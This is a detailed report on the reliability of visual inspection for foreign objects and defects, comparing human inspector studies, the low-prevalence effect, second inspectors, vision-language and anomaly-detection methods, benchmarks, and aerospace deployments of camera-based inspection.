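Judi See, who works on human factors at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, tested 82 inspectors from the nuclear weapons programme on 140 parts (*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 2015). The parts had eight possible kinds of defect, including tears, creases and fingerprints. They were foil tabs from components that matter for both detonation and safety, according to slides from the project (See, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, 2014). The plan was to recruit people with at least a year's experience and train them on the tabs until they got 90% right.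 The inspectors then took about a minute per tab.

The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. Their overall accuracy was therefore between 65% and 85%, depending on how many of the parts were defective. In a factory where one part in 1,000 is defective, inspectors like these would reject about 350 good parts for every defective part made. According to See, so many false alarms are unusual in visual inspection. Accuracy also varied widely by type of defect, from about 10% to 90% in the preliminary results.

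In an older experiment, in early 1995, 12 inspectors from four airlines each spent two days in an Albuquerque hangar with a retired Boeing 737. The *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), published by the FAA, the US air-safety regulator, gives their results. Their tasks included finding cracks growing out from under rivet heads in a row of test panels and checking tie-clips, small brackets inside the top of the fuselage. The percentages below for the 737 experiment are averages, with the range between inspectors in brackets.

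| Task | Items | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil tabs (82 inspectors) | 140 parts | 85% | 35% |
| Test panels (12 inspectors) | 117 cracks, 382 sites without one | 46% (19–66%) | 3% (0.5–10%) |
| Tie-clips (11 inspectors) | 24 cracked clips, 74 sound ones | 70% (50–88%) | 4% (1–16%) |

The low detection rates are less alarming than they look because many of the cracks were smaller than those manufacturers and airlines count on inspectors to find. Still, the inspectors found only about 72% of 13 flaws on the aircraft that the researchers considered easy to see. A false alarm often meant only that the inspector wanted to check the spot with an instrument.

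Two inspectors found nearly the same number of the cracks in the panels, 69 and 73, but one raised two false alarms and the other raised 40.

The inspectors' ranking also changed from task to task. One inspector found the most cracks in the panels (77) but the fewest of the 64 flaws listed for the aircraft (10). Another found the fewest cracks in the panels (22) but tied for the most flaws found on the aircraft (34). The FAA researchers suspected that the second inspector didn't expect a crack to look like those in the panels. They also noticed that the first inspector disliked uncomfortable positions and looked from further away.

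How well people score therefore depends heavily on who takes the test and what they inspect. Twelve inspectors are also too few to reveal small differences between groups. On the panels, the median crack length at which inspectors reached 90% detection was about 6.6 millimetres. The researchers calculated that a second group of 12 would have to do at least 27% better or 37% worse to be considered different from the first.

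### How inspectors miss things

An inspector has to notice something and then judge it correctly. The FAA researchers separated the two steps by watching videotapes of 11 inspectors working on the panels. They counted the search as successful if an inspector paused at a cracked rivet and moved the torch or their head for a better view.

Inspectors paused at only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets, about half on average. When they paused, they decided correctly about 84% of the time, and two inspectors made no wrong decisions. All the inspectors needed to search better, and better judgement would also have helped a few.

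Software that examines every part of every frame could prevent many search errors of this kind. But in a borescope inspection, the inspector does some of the searching by deciding where to point the camera.

Poor access also caused inspectors to miss defects on the aircraft. Only five of the 12 inspectors reported a long bulkhead crack that was partly hidden behind a fixture, although their instructions included a drawing of that spot. One of the five said the drawing had led them to the crack. Others had glanced at their instructions at the start and put them aside.

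Better lighting made little difference in a separate experiment. In it, 24 aircraft workers, half of them qualified inspectors, searched the panels in dim and bright surroundings, using an ordinary torch and one with a lens that spread the light evenly. They found between 45% and 51% of cracked rivets in each of the four conditions, and the differences were not statistically significant. The panels were bare metal at eye level, lit by a torch a few inches away. Lighting may matter more inside a shiny tube, where reflections can look like chips.

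Experience made a modest difference. The qualified inspectors found 53% of the cracked rivets, and the mechanics and other workers found 44%. Peters, Stone and colleagues report in *Better Than Hit or Miss* that teaching inspectors of metal castings to scan in regular rows increased the share of the surface they looked at, but the inspectors still had trouble telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones.

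The effects of time pressure and fatigue are less clear. See and colleagues say that too little time leads to misses and too much leads to false alarms, and they cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection. In the 737 experiment, the time an inspector spent on the panels did not predict the result, but inspectors who were slower across all their tasks found more cracked tie-clips, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This may be because careful people work slowly, in which case telling a fast inspector to slow down would help less than the correlation suggests.

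### Rare objects

About a quarter of the tie-clips in the 737 experiment had cracks. Defects are much rarer in factory inspection, and some critical ones turn up only once or twice a year, according to *Design of an aid to visual inspection workstation* (2016).

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people are more likely to miss an item simply because it is rare. Volunteers searched artificial images of luggage for forbidden items. When the share of images containing a forbidden item fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

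Many experiments have repeated the result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they answered "present". This threshold rose by a large amount, 1.8 standard deviations on average, but people's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Rarity therefore makes people miss more targets but usually also raise fewer false alarms. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices.

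The true effect may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. The effect was also larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback reminded them how rare the targets were. Factory inspectors seldom get such feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in laboratory experiments.

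In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, but defects in factories can be far rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), studied much rarer targets and found that detection fell with the logarithm of target frequency. Their data came from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

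One possible cause is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses of the 60 people whose data the researchers kept, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This is hard to reconcile with Caruso and colleagues' result, since mind wandering should make people worse at telling targets from other things, so it is probably only part of the explanation. Mind wandering doesn't affect software, but a model trained on examples in which objects are rare may also become biased toward classifying parts as clean.

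The effect is difficult to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback worked, and this also produced more false alarms.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested a similar idea by planting known targets throughout the task and telling people afterwards whether they had found them. People missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Inspectors at a factory that plants washers in its tubes may therefore get better at finding washers but not much better at finding slivers of metal.

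### A second inspector

Another obvious remedy is to have someone else check the same part. If the first inspector misses a share *m* of the defects, and the second inspector misses a share *s* of those, then

combined detection rate = 1 − m × s

If each inspector finds 85% of defects and their misses are independent, *m* and *s* are both 0.15, and the two inspectors together find 1 − 0.15², or 97.75%, of defects. If they always miss the same defects, *s* is 1 and together they find 85%, the same as either alone.

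A second inspector also adds false alarms. With See's figures and independent errors, the result depends on the rule for rejecting a part:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector decides | 85% | 35% |
| Reject if either inspector objects | 97.75% | 57.75% |
| Reject only if both object | 72.25% | 12.25% |

Real inspectors tend to miss the same flaws. For each of the 64 flaws on the Boeing 737, the FAA counted how many of the 12 inspectors found it. These counts show that a single inspector found about 41% of the flaws on average. If misses were independent, two inspectors would together find about 65%. The average for all possible pairs is about 59%, because the second inspector finds only 32% of what the first one misses. The real overlap must be greater still, because nearly all the flaws were listed only because at least one inspector found them, so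 the counts leave out cracks that all 12 missed.

A factory can save labour by sending a second inspector only the parts that the first was unsure about. See tried this by having inspectors recheck 40 parts that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. Early results looked promising, but See concluded that the method was neither effective nor efficient. It can't catch errors that the first inspector makes with confidence, and an inspector who never noticed a defect has little reason to feel unsure.

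### Relying on the machine

When one of two checkers is a machine, the person may stop checking properly and accept the machine's result. This over-reliance leads the person to miss the same defects as the machine, even if the two would have made different mistakes working alone.

See and colleagues explain that automation can turn an active search into passive supervision. Someone who only watches a system that is almost always right has little to do, and their attention fades faster. If the machine searches and the person makes the final decision, errors in the person's judgement matter more.

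The airline inspectors in the 737 experiment had no AI, but they still relied on other people's work. All 12 reported a fuselage frame that had broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches above the break. At least one inspector moved on because the repair crew would splice the whole frame anyway, remarking, "There's no sense in looking around here any more". Another used a magnifying glass to search for a crack he expected at a particular spot and missed a 1.5-inch crack three inches away. An AI's mark on a video could similarly draw an inspector's attention to one glint and away from the chip next to it.

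People and AI can still work well together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Those that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The figures imply that fewer than 1% of the women had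 cancer, so the targets were rare. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial is weak evidence about a factory where people see only what the AI flags. Mammograms are also much more uniform than borescope video. And the researchers could count missed cancers by following the women for two years, while a chip missed in a tube may never be discovered, because it may fly without doing any harm or burn up with the engine.

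In a factory, how well people find objects depends heavily on which images they review. In the earlier example of a million images with 1,000 objects, a model with a 99.9% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate flags 1,998 images, half of which show an object. These are easy for a person to review, because objects are common among them and the model can mark where to look. The other 998,002 images contain a single object. It is rarer than the ultra-rare targets in Mitroff and Biggs's study, but if people found it as often as the players found those, a reviewer who checked every image would have a 27% chance of spotting it. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reviewer would also raise almost 10,000 false alarms.

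Reviewing only the flagged images is much more efficient, but it can lower the detection rate. If a person has to confirm each alarm before anyone acts, an object is caught only when the system flags it and the reviewer recognises it. A reviewer who recognises 94% of the objects in the flagged images reduces the system's detection rate from 99.9% to 93.9%, about the same as SpaceX's figure for people working without Grok. The reviewer should do better than 94% when the object has already been pointed out, but the inspectors who paused at a cracked rivet still made the wrong call about one time in six. Requiring a physical check of the tube before anyone overrules an alarm would be safer.

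### One model for every part

A factory with many human inspectors benefits because they have different blind spots. Suppose a worn drill leaves the same kind of sliver in 20 tubes, and a different inspector checks each tube. If each inspector has an independent 85% chance of finding the sliver, there is a 97.75% chance that at least one of the first two will find one. Workers can then trace it to the drill and reopen the other tubes. Even if each inspector has only a 10% chance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will find a sliver.

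A single model that mistakes this kind of sliver for a reflection may pass all 20 tubes. Its detection rate could still be 99.9% if only one in 1,000 test objects is such a sliver. Running it again on the same video wouldn't help much, because it would probably make the same mistake.

If the model finds 99.9% of objects and a person who checks everything it checks finds 94%, together they would find 99.994%, provided their misses are independent. If the person misses everything the model misses, the combined rate stays at 99.9%. They are more likely to miss the same objects if the model learned from the inspectors' verdicts or if the person sees the model's answer first. Inspectors can't be swayed by Grok's verdict if they record their own first. A second camera angle or a different method, such as the millimetre-wave radar in SpaceX's job advert, could also find objects that don't show up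 in the video.

SpaceX could measure how often inspectors miss the same objects as Grok by showing them the test videos in which Grok missed an object, mixed with other videos, without telling them Grok's results. But a model that detects 99.9% of objects makes few mistakes, so SpaceX would need about 30,000 test objects to collect 30 misses.

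## How a vision model searches an image, and how such models score

Which objects a model misses depends largely on how it processes an image. xAI's developer guide, *Image Understanding*, does not explain how Grok does this, but most vision-language models share a basic design. *SemiFA* (2026), a paper on semiconductor failure analysis, describes a well-known example, LLaVA. LLaVA has a vision encoder that turns an image into numbers, a language model that produces text, and a projection layer that connects the two.

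Suppose an inspector gives such a model a photograph of a tube and asks whether there is a foreign object in it.

1. Software scales the photograph to a size the encoder accepts and cuts it into small square patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 336 × 336 pixels yields 24 × 24, or 576, patches.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch looks like. It takes the other patches into account, so the vector for a bright spot also depends on the metal around the spot.
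3. The projection layer converts the vectors into the format the language model uses for words. Pieces of image and pieces of text are now both tokens, the units the model works with.
4. The language model processes the image tokens together with the instruction and any reference pictures, such as a photograph of the same tube when it was clean. It calculates how strongly each token should influence the others, which can link the word "chip" in the instruction to a bright patch in the picture.
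5. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token of its answer, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. If "clean" comes out as more probable than "not clean", the tube usually passes.

The encoder's training determines what it picks up. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, learned from 400 million images paired with text, according to *Beyond CLIP* (2026). Few captions mention burrs or weld spatter. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of inspection methods, warns that many defects are small or specific to one material or process, and may not match broad text descriptions.

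Because SpaceX owns Grok, it could check the probability Grok assigns to "not clean" instead of only the final answer, and raise an alarm when that probability exceeds an adjustable threshold, such as 5%. But the probabilities may be too close together for this to be useful. In the manufacturing cases that *Beyond CLIP* examines, CLIP's defect probabilities were clustered in a narrow range, where a small change in the threshold can flip many verdicts.

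According to xAI's guide, developers can send Grok any number of images, each up to 20 MiB, and mix them with text in any order. A request can therefore include pictures of clean tubes for comparison. The guide covers only still images, so an outside customer would have to split borescope footage into frames.

### How many pixels a chip covers

Take a photograph that is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high and covers 1.5 metres of hardware from side to side. Each pixel covers 0.375 millimetres, so a 3-millimetre chip spans 8 pixels. If software shrinks the photograph, the chip shrinks with it:

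| Width of the image | Width of the chip | Area of a square chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pixels | 8 pixels | 64 pixels |
| 1,000 pixels | 2 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 336 pixels | 0.7 pixels | Half a pixel |

At 336 pixels, the chip's brightness blends into that of the surrounding metal, and no later step can recover it. According to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), most vision-language models use encoders that shrink images to 224 or 336 pixels a side, and a reduction from 640 to 336 pixels is enough to suppress small defects. The photograph in the example shrinks by six times as much.

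The usual remedy is to cut the photograph into tiles and run the encoder on each one. According to *image understanding*, an unofficial copy of xAI's 2025 documentation, Grok divided each image into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and used 256 tokens per tile. It allowed at most six tiles plus an extra one, for a maximum of 1,792 tokens. Six tiles in a three-by-two grid would fit the example photograph scaled to about 1,200 pixels wide, at which size the chip spans 2.4 pixels. xAI's current guide doesn't mention these limits, so newer versions of Grok may take in more detail.

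To keep the chip at 8 pixels, SpaceX could cut the photograph up before sending it. It would need 9 × 7, or 63, tiles. At 256 tokens each, plus 256 for an overview, this comes to 16,384 tokens, about nine times the old maximum. Tiling has other costs too:

- A chip can land on the border between two tiles. An overlap of 48 pixels solves this for anything up to 48 pixels wide but raises the number of tiles to 80.
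- False alarms add up across tiles, as they do across images of one part. At 0.1% per tile, the system flags up to about 6% of clean photographs.
- A tile covers only 17 centimetres of hardware. A bright spot that is obviously one of a row of rivets in the full photograph may look like a loose object in a tile.

The price depends mostly on how much the model writes before it answers. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) had Grok 4.6 judge 1,378 images, which cost about 1.8 cents per image at list prices. Most of that paid for about 2,600 tokens of reasoning per image. At the same rate, judging 63 tiles separately would cost about $1.14 per photograph. SpaceX pays only for its own computing, but judging the tiles would still take 63 times as much computing as judging a single image.

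Some models can choose where to zoom in on a picture. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions about small details in crowded pictures, such as street views and bookshelves. In 99% of the questions, the detail took up no more than 1% of the picture. No model got more than 18% right from the whole picture alone. When the models could crop the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 56% right with about four crops per question, compared with 63% for a majority vote of three people. GPT-5.4 made 11 crops per question but got only 31% right, so zooming in more often doesn't help much if the model zooms in on the wrong places.

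The questions in that test also specified what to look for. An inspector looking for debris has to check everywhere, but a model that chooses its own crops processes only those areas up close. Tiling the whole image is therefore safer, though it takes more computation.

A borescope avoids much of the resolution problem by getting close to the surface. If an image 1,000 pixels wide covers 50 millimetres of tube wall, a 3-millimetre chip spans 60 pixels. A chip further down the tube looks smaller at first but larger as the camera approaches. Resolution is a bigger problem for photographs of whole assemblies.

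### Other ways to find an object

A vision-language model is a fairly unusual choice for this job. Many inspection systems use an object detector, which learns from images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. *FOD-A* (Munyer, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides a dataset of such images for airports, with 31 categories of object and more than 30,000 labelled examples. A detector shows exactly where an object is, but it may miss one that resembles nothing in its training data. A rocket factory could build its own dataset by planting objects and photographing them.

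Anomaly detection needs only pictures of clean parts. A common method is PatchCore, from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021). The numbers below are for a version described in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026).

1. The factory collects 200 to 300 pictures of clean parts of one type, and software scales them to 224 × 224 pixels.
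2. A neural network that has already learned to recognise everyday things turns each picture into 784 vectors, one for each patch in a 28 × 28 grid. PatchCore takes these from the network's middle layers, because the last layers are too specialised in naming everyday things. Each vector also includes some information from neighbouring patches.
3. With 250 pictures, this gives 196,000 vectors, too many to search quickly. PatchCore keeps a smaller selection, the memory bank, by repeatedly adding the vector that is furthest from those already in it. This way, rare but normal features such as a weld bead stay in the bank, while thousands of near-identical patches of bare metal drop out.
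4. For each patch of a new picture, PatchCore measures how far its vector is from the nearest vectors in the bank. This version averages the distances to the nine nearest.
5. The largest of the 784 distances becomes the score for the whole picture:

score = max over all patches (average distance to the 9 nearest vectors in the bank)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch of bare metal typically has a distance of 1 and a patch of weld bead 2, since the bank contains both. A patch showing a chip has a distance of 5 because it is unlike anything in the bank. If the threshold is 3, that one patch is enough to flag the picture, even though the other 783 look normal. PatchCore can flag a chip without having been shown one, and it would flag a lost glove the same way. But it would also flag a harmless reflection that never appeared in the clean pictures.

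People can correct such mistakes by editing the memory bank, without retraining the network. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* reports that the bank's degree of undersampling predicts where correction helps. *AnomalousPatchCore* (2024) explores how to use pictures of known defects as well.

Software can also compare a picture with a reference, either an earlier photograph of the same spot or an image computed from the part's digital design model. It lines up the two and flags whatever differs. The alignment must be precise. In the example photograph, an 8-pixel error would make every edge look like a difference as wide as the chip. A borescope never takes exactly the same path twice, so this method works better with a camera on a fixed mount. Design models also leave out tool marks and other harmless features of real parts, so the software can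 flag those too.

| Method | What the factory has to supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Many labelled pictures of each kind of object | May ignore unfamiliar objects |
| Anomaly detection | A few hundred pictures of each clean part | Flags harmless changes |
| Comparison with a reference | A photograph or design model for every view | Needs precise alignment |
| Vision-language model | A written instruction, and reference pictures if available | Less reliable on small details |

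### Combining Grok with other software

Dontchev described Grok analysing the video and mentioned no other software, but SpaceX may also use other software. An anomaly detector set to a low threshold could scan every tile, and Grok could then assess only the flagged tiles. If the detector flags 2% of tiles, Grok would assess an average of 1.3 tiles per photograph instead of 63, and the cost at list prices would fall from $1.14 to about 2 cents. The risk is that the detector misses a chip and Grok never receives the tile containing it.

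*Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, EAGLE, in which a detector based on PatchCore marks suspicious areas and a vision-language model takes the marks into account. SpaceX could also run both methods on every frame and raise an alarm if either finds something. As with a second inspector, this would cause more false alarms, but the two methods work so differently that they probably miss different objects.

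### Benchmarks for anomaly detection

For years, the standard benchmark (a shared test for comparing methods) was MVTec AD, which the machine-vision company MVTec released in 2019. It has 15 categories of objects and surfaces, with 4,096 normal pictures and 1,258 showing defects, according to *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025). Methods learn from normal pictures and must then find defects in new ones.

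*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) notes that by 2025 the best methods were often less than one percentage point apart in AU-PRO, which measures how well a method marks the defective area. AU-PRO gives small defects as much weight as large ones, according to *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026).

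Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defective picture gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A factory can't tell from an AUROC of 99% how many defects it will miss at the threshold it uses, though the figure is easy to mistake for accuracy. Researchers also calculate AUROC for individual pixels, which makes a method look even better because nearly all pixels are normal. *ISP-AD* (2025), which tests methods on real factory data, found pixel-level scores above 99% misleading. EfficientAD had a false-alarm rate of only 0.3% but was prone to misjudging small defects. Small, faint spots kept the detection rate of another method, GLASS, down to 92.6%.

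MVTec AD's pictures are also unusually tidy, with the parts in the same position against a plain background. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026), replacing the backgrounds with random textures lowered scores by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) shows that two methods that do exceptionally well on MVTec AD fail on pictures from real production.

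Heckler-Kram and colleagues designed MVTec AD 2 to be harder. It has more than 8,000 high-resolution pictures of eight kinds of product, including transparent and overlapping objects. Some defects are extremely small, and some test pictures have lighting that may not appear in the training pictures. MVTec keeps the answers to part of the test secret, so developers must submit their results to its server. In 2025, the best methods averaged less than 60% on AU-PRO.

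One of the eight categories, rice with bits of plastic in it, is close to a search for foreign objects. Some of the bits cover less than 0.1% of the picture, according to *SuperAD* (2025). Mainstream methods scored below 30% on both the rice and metal cans. In the 1.5-metre photograph, an object covering 0.1% of the area would be 41 millimetres across, and the 3-millimetre chip has less than a hundredth of that object's area. However, rice is a messier background than the inside of a clean tube, and a method can detect an object but still get a low AU-PRO because it marks the object imprecisely.

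### General models as inspectors

*MMAD* (2024) was the first large test of general vision-language models on industrial inspection. It has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 pictures, many of them from MVTec AD. The questions cover seven tasks, from deciding whether anything is wrong to naming the product. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, averaged 74.9%, which is far below what industry needs, according to the paper.

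Chen, Huang and colleagues report newer results from tests in which each model was also given one picture of a normal product for comparison. The table shows each model's share of correct answers to the normal-or-defective question and its average across all seven tasks.

| Who or what answered | Normal or defective | All seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2% | 86.7% |
| Other people | 86.9% | 78.7% |
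| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 81.2% |
| EVAD | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 74.9% |

The averages overstate how good the models are at inspection. GPT-5.5 correctly answers 95.2% of the questions about which product is in the picture, compared with 86.1% for human experts, but a factory already knows which product it is inspecting. On the question a factory cares about most, GPT-5.5 is only slightly better than the much older GPT-4o. The comparison does not include stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra. *RobustMAD* (2026) also criticises MMAD's multiple-choice format as unlike the open-ended questions that inspectors ask.

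EVAD, the researchers' own method, uses a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with no further training, to take a closer look at parts of a picture. The model first judges the whole picture and names up to three places to check. Software then examines those places and up to 16 more, zooming in for detail or out for context, and the model compares each with the normal picture. Finally, the model reconsiders its first answer using up to three of the most informative views. On MVTec AD's pictures, this corrected 38 missed defects and 17 false alarms, and introduced 5 misses and 9 false alarms. But on VisA, another of MMAD's four sources, the share of correct normal-or-defective verdicts fell from 82.4% to 80.8%.

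Models did much worse on surface defects in *FORGE* (Jian, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated cracks, cuts, dents and deformations on 3D scans of real parts and showed 18 models each part from three sides. The models had to name the defect or answer that the part was good, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They scored between 9% and 28%. The best score rose to 36% when the models were given pictures of good parts for comparison, and to 47% when they were given two solved examples. The computer-generated views may lack details that a photograph would show. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also no longer the newest.

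None of these tests included Grok, but Perrault and colleagues tested 26 models, including Grok 4.6, on realistic pictures they had generated of rooftop solar installations and damaged cars. They asked the models whether each picture was adequate proof of a piece of work, such as a legible close-up of a label, and also asked about what it showed.

Grok accepted 19% of the inadequate pictures and rejected 28% of the adequate ones. It ranked 14th, with 0.54 on a score from 0 to 1 that combines both kinds of error. GPT-6 Astra led with 0.61, and a single human rater got 0.59. People often disagreed about which pictures were adequate, so part of the error comes from vague instructions. On the questions about content, Grok ranked tenth with 0.78, and Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 0.84. Grok is therefore an average model on this benchmark, although SpaceX may be using a newer or specially trained version.

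One of the content questions, whether a bolt is present in a roof bracket, is unusually close to looking for a loose part. The bolt was there and at least half visible in every picture that counted for this question, so the score is the share of bolts a model detected. The 26 models averaged 67%, and the best reached 82%. They were far better at reading text, averaging 90% or more for most labels and numbers. The pictures are artificial, but when the researchers tried three of the questions on real photographs, the models ranked in a similar order.

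### Tests with foreign objects

Most published work on finding foreign objects with cameras is about runways. *Foreign Object Debris Detection for Airport Pavement Images* (2022) describes a method that would also make sense in a factory. The software learns, without any labelled debris, to pick out areas that don't look like pavement. It then crops those areas and passes them to a second model that identifies the object. *Human-Assisted Robotic Detection of Foreign Object Debris Inside Confined Spaces* (2022) is closer to SpaceX's problem. It describes a robot that looks for debris inside ships with a person's help and tracks its search with a probability map.

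There seems to be no public benchmark for detecting foreign objects in rocket engines, tanks or pipes, probably in part because export restrictions on rocket technology make it hard for companies to publish footage of these parts.

### Where models go wrong

Reflections are a particular problem in metal tubes. MVTec AD 2 includes sheet metal with mirror-like reflections for this reason. A borescope's lamp moves with its camera, so a reflection slides across the metal as the probe advances, while a chip stays in place. A model could use this difference to tell a reflection from a chip, but only if it gets several frames together.

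New part designs mostly cause false alarms. If engineers add a bracket, PatchCore will flag it on every part until someone adds pictures of the new design to the memory bank. A reference photograph goes out of date in the same way. With a vision-language model, an inspector can describe the bracket in the instruction, but the model may not match the description to the bracket in the picture.

Detectors limited to a fixed list of categories have the most trouble with unfamiliar objects. Vision-language models are trained on far more kinds of object, but they struggle to distinguish similar parts. In another test, Jian and colleagues asked five models to identify which part was missing from a set. The models usually recognised that a washer was missing but often couldn't identify which one. They identified a missing flat washer in only 23% to 60% of photographs. One model, Seed 1.6, also reported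 a missing part in 57% of complete sets.

*A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* warns that general models write fluent inspection reports with incorrect maintenance codes and procedures that don't exist. The wording of a request can also change what a model reports. Perrault and colleagues asked nine models about 150 pictures, varying the wording. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported a fault in 125 of the pictures when it had to say first whether the picture was adequate, and in 66 when it only had to describe what was there. The order made no clear difference for seven of the nine models, so a factory can avoid the problem by testing its prompt on the model it plans to use.

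### Training on a factory's own pictures

The simplest way to adapt a model is to put examples in the request. In one of Jian and colleagues' tests, the models had to pick out the part that didn't belong in a batch. On photographs, Gemini 3 Flash got 72% right without examples, 76% with pictures of correct batches and 82% with two solved examples. Claude Opus 4.5 got 59%, 56% and 61% under the same conditions, so reference pictures alone don't always help.

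Fine-tuning goes further by adjusting the model itself on new examples. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to find the wrong screw in a batch and then tested it on nuts. Its accuracy rose from about 28%, barely better than guessing, to about 54%, a relative gain of 90.8%. This put it level with a model 78 times its size. In a similar test with photographs of assembled parts, the gain was 27%.

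Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee better inspection. AnomalyGPT, a model trained to find defects, answers 65.6% of MMAD's normal-or-defective questions correctly, compared with 73.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no such training. AnomalyGPT builds on an older model, so a good recent model can outperform a weaker one that has had specialised training.

SpaceX would have an easier task than Jian and colleagues did, because it could train Grok on the same kinds of tube it later inspects. To test Grok fairly, it would have to keep entire tubes out of the training data, not just individual frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

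## Automated inspection in use in aerospace, and the rules for accepting it

Aircraft makers and air forces already inspect hardware with cameras and AI, but a person nearly always makes the final decision. Most of their published results are about time saved. Few include a detection rate, and even fewer include a false-alarm rate.

### Robot dogs and drones at Robins

Warner Robins Air Logistics Complex, a US Air Force depot in Georgia, overhauls transport aircraft such as the C-130. Technicians inspect the outside of each aircraft when it arrives and before it leaves, sometimes wearing a harness to get within arm's length of the surface. In 2025 the depot held a showcase for companies that might speed up these inspections. The depot chose Asylon, a maker of security robots, from six finalists, according to SBCC's *Innovative Small Business Asylon Robotics Advances Air Force Aircraft Inspection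 Modernization* (2026). SBCC, which helped organise the showcase, values the contract at $2.34 million.

Asylon's system, MARIA, uses a quadcopter and a robot dog with high-resolution cameras. Crowley (2026) explains in *Asylon Awarded Phase III U.S. Air Force Aircraft Inspection Contract* that its software combines the pictures with laser measurements in a 3D view of the aircraft, which maintainers then review. Crowley calls the inspections "unattended", which seems to refer only to collecting the images. In *Georgia air force base adopts robot dogs, drones to inspect airplanes*, Kovac (2026) quotes Jake Dickson, the depot's technical director, as saying "there's always a human in the loop".

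The system is still being tested. Asylon flew the first test in April 2026, and its staff visit every month to check details such as radio coverage and battery endurance. *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* (South, 2026) reports that the Air Force's maintainers have mostly watched so far. Kovac reports that the depot has spent about $2.35 million and expects the total to reach $10 million by late summer 2027, when the system should be fully operational with three robot dogs and four quadcopters. In December 2026, Asylon also announced a contract to add Digit, a humanoid robot, for hands-on work.

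Exyn, which makes robots that map their surroundings without GPS, has a separate agreement with the depot. According to *Autonomous Aircraft Inspection Test Planned At Warner Robins* (Ryan, 2026), Exyn planned a demonstration for October 2026 and regular work from January 2027, but did not specify the aircraft or the type of inspection.

### Boeing's damage detector

Boeing's system is further along. A drone from its partner Near Earth Autonomy photographs the aircraft, and Boeing's software looks for damage such as corrosion, missing seals and peeling paint. It draws boxes around anything that looks wrong, and experts review them, as Demarest (2024) describes in *Boeing expands drone exams to Lockheed C-5 with eye on broader fleet*. The partners started with C-17 transport aircraft in Hawaii and now offer the system to military and commercial customers for any type of aircraft, according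 to Ransick, Gatto and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous Inspection*.

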